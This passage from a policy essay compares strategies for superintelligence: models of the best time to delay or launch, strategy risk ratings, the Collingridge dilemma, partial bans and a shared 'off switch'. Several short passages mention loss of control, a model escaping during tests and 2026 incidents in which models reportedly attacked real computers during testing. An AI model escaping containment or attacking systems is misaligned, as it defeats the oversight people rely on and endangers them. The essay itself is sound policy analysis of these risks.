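Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as engineered diseases. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the others. For example, suppose that the risk from AI is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, and that superintelligence would prevent other catastrophes with a combined chance of 0.1% a year. The first year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by one percentage point and adds 0.1 points of risk from other catastrophes. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 22 years. If the other catastrophes had a combined chance of 1% a year, waiting would hardly be worthwhile.

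### How much risk the benefits could justify

The discussion so far has considered only how to avoid catastrophe, but prevention also deprives people of whatever good superintelligence would have done them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for those benefits. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so even infinite income has a limited value.

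Jones assumes that incomes would grow by 2% a year without advanced AI, that people live 100 years on average, and that a year of life is worth six years of an average American's consumption. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking under these assumptions.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes income infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles lifespans |
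|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Economists usually take γ to be above 1, and if they are right, wealth alone justifies very little risk, no matter how much AI produces. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches the same result with a later model. Longer lives justify far more risk, because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss. The case for building superintelligence soon therefore depends more on medical advances than on economic growth.

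Jones does not consider that society could wait while researchers made AI safer, or that many people think human extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Both points would favour caution. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Houlden's forum post on *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends the model to decisions about pausing. In 2025 Houlden found an error in his code, and under the corrected version a pause is the better choice in some cases. Policymakers should be slow to rely on results that change so easily.

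### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He centres his argument on medicine, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, and people's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

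(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% risk of extinction, and the model has the same limitation as Jones's. Bostrom notes that x could instead stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill. Under the model, it would then be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would consider monstrous.

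A government can also wait, so in Bostrom's next model, the risk falls each year as safety research advances. During each year of waiting, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, it is better to wait until the risk falls to just under 20% and then launch, because at that level the benefit of another year's research is about equal to the harm from the delay. The table gives the best waiting time for several starting risks.

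| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom says that his other assumptions shift these results without overturning them, which is fair for most of the table, but some entries change a lot. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is zero. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, the best wait is 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is zero again. If extra years of life also gradually lose their value, it is about four years. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

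Bostrom also left out future generations, who matter more than anything else in the table to people whose main concern is human extinction. A 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year justified a wait of about 22 years in the earlier calculation, which counted only catastrophes. The same figures justify no wait in Bostrom's model, because so many living people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Even people alive now have different interests. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about four years for someone who expects to live another 60 years, and none for someone who expects to live another ten.

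Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment. A developer with a lead could do this without a treaty, and the pause would end by itself when its rivals caught up. Anthropic's rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model in research is a small step in this direction.

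Bostrom's late pause begins after somebody has trained the dangerous model, which Peter Barnett wants governments to prevent. If Barnett is right that such a model would be very hard to contain, the safest period for research would otherwise be the most dangerous. Bostrom's plan therefore depends on nobody stealing the model's weights and the model not escaping during tests. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give little reason to assume that either condition would hold.

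Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects more strongly. In *full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy and lists many ways a pause could do good or harm. But he also sums up the analysis as advice to move quickly towards the capability, so Häggström has not misread him.

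### Four strategies compared

Barnett and Scher compare whole strategies, listing the advantages and drawbacks of each and rating how much it exposes the world to four dangers. They consider an international halt, a US government project to build superintelligence first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. The table gives their ratings.

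| Strategy | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War between great powers | Lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Threats of sabotage | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |

Their case against the national project is persuasive. They list seven things it would have to do, including staying ahead of other countries, keeping the system under control and avoiding a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the project would manage all seven only about 21% of the time. (An international halt also needs many things to go right, so its supporters can't use this arithmetic against everyone else.)

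The ratings are weaker evidence for preferring a halt over controlled use. They describe each strategy once it is in place, so they leave out q, the chance that prevention holds. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks, and they admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, since governments would still have to decide how to resume development. They also don't rate a strict licensing system with independent audits and secure laboratories. The closest option in their table is light regulation, and most supporters of controlled use would want much stricter rules.

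### The Collingridge dilemma

All these calculations need numbers that nobody has. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

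Refrigerants called CFCs are a good example. Chemists developed them in 1928 as a safe replacement for poisonous gases. Nobody knew until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then companies were using them in refrigerators and spray cans around the world. But the dilemma can sometimes be overcome. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase CFCs down, and manufacturers found substitutes.

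In the model, the dilemma means that governments learn r1 and r2 while q is falling. A ban might hold early on, because training still needs huge data centres, but its supporters can't yet prove that the danger is real. Later they may have the proof, but by then more people will know how to train advanced models and more of the economy will rely on them. Peter Barnett expects armies and companies to grow dependent on AI, and people to grow attached to AI companions. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

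Collingridge advised making choices that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. This seems to favour prevention, because a government can lift a ban but cannot undo an extinction or recall model weights that have been copied. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling relate his work to later efforts to make innovation responsible and accountable.

Waiting to learn how dangerous superintelligence is can reduce the risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 2% or 30%, and that five years of research would reveal which. Building now carries an overall risk of 16%, while waiting and then building only if the risk is 2% carries an overall risk of 1%. But this works only if researchers can find the answer without building the system, which Collingridge's dilemma gives reason to doubt. Testing weaker models can provide part of the answer. For instance,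 the accidents of 2026 showed that models will attack real computers during a test, at a time when governments could still find the largest data centres.

A ban might also be hard to lift. Bostrom warns that people could postpone a launch again and again. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have a reason to wait a little longer. Competition normally prevents this, so the danger is greatest under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, which is also the kind most likely to hold.

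### Speeding up the defences

Governments have options besides a complete ban and controls on finished models. One is differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. McAleese recommends it, and so do many people who disagree about bans, since much of it needs no treaty. For example, a government could pay for research on understanding AI systems, or for vaccines that work against many diseases.

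Whether this favours prevention or control depends on who uses the results. Suppose that r1 is 5% and r2 is 10%, so prevention needs a 50% chance of holding. If only careful developers adopt the new safety methods and r1 falls to 2%, the threshold rises to 80%, which favours controlled use. If careless developers adopt them too, and the risks fall to 4% and 5%, the threshold drops to 20%. Both policies become safer in the second case, which is a strong argument for publishing safety methods that don't also make models more capable.

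Many do, however. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. Defence can also be harder than attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that faster defensive research would be enough by itself, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against.

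### Banning one class of systems

Another option is to ban only the most dangerous systems and permit narrow tools. Dan Hendrycks and the essay *Keep the Future Human* favour versions of this. Hunt also wants strict rules only for the most powerful models, so that useful applications can flourish.

Bostrom's paper contains an unexpected argument for this option. His case for haste depends on the current death rate, which narrow medical tools might lower. He imagines that treatments cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would then harm living people less than a ten-year wait would today. So the more medicine can advance under a partial ban, the longer the ban is worth keeping.

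The line between tools and agents is hard to draw. A language model that only answers questions looks like a tool, but a short program can turn it into an agent by feeding its answers back to it as new instructions and letting it act on a computer. A ban on agents would therefore be easy to evade unless it also limited the capability of general models. Buyers would also push for more autonomy. Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous systems to outperform tools in nearly every job, and a company could cross the line gradually by selling a slightly more independent "tool" each year, without ever obviously breaking the rules.

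### A prohibition with conditions

The October 2025 statement against superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Its signatories don't have to agree on how dangerous superintelligence is, or on whether anyone should ever build it, which is probably part of why so many different people signed.

The conditions are much vaguer than a compute threshold. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how many dissenters a consensus can have. A strict standard could let a few sceptics make the ban permanent, while a loose one could let AI companies hire enough experts to declare the problem solved. One accident or one cure could change public opinion. Two countries might also disagree about whether the conditions had been met, which would give the more optimistic one an excuse to start. A treaty could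 reduce these problems by naming a panel and the tests that a system must pass, though Collingridge's dilemma would make the tests hard to write in advance.

Hunt, who supports such a moratorium, says Britain has regulated powerful technologies, such as fertility treatment, before they fully materialised. But the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and Parliament didn't pass its main law on fertility treatment until 1990. Britain let doctors develop the treatment and then licensed the clinics, so the case is a better precedent for controlled use than for a moratorium.

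### Building the means to stop

Barnett and Scher recognise that governments aren't yet willing to halt AI development. For now, they mainly ask governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous projects everywhere, and to use it only once governments agree that they should. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction might support this too, because the same powers would help against terrorists or a stolen model.

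In the model, the off switch raises q, the chance that a ban holds. Suppose that a ban imposed in an emergency would have a 20% chance of holding today, but a 60% chance if governments had already tracked the chips and trained inspectors. With r1 at 5% and r2 at 10%, controlled use is safer without these preparations and prevention is safer with them. A government that dismisses prevention as unenforceable is therefore overlooking that it could make a ban easier to enforce.

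The plan fails if governments never use the switch. Peter Barnett says there may be no clear sign that a point of no return is close, so leaders could keep waiting for better evidence until it was too late. Developers might even take more risks with an unused switch in place, because everyone would assume that somebody could stop them in time. Barnett and Scher also concede that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest that several countries share control. A switch that worked only in America would leave China free to continue, so both countries would have to build it.

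Even a short pause of the kind Bostrom prefers might need some of these preparations. If American and Chinese developers were level when dangerous systems became possible, neither would have a lead it could use for safety work. Bostrom suggests that the two countries might then agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. They could do that at short notice only if they had already agreed who the inspectors would be and what they could see.
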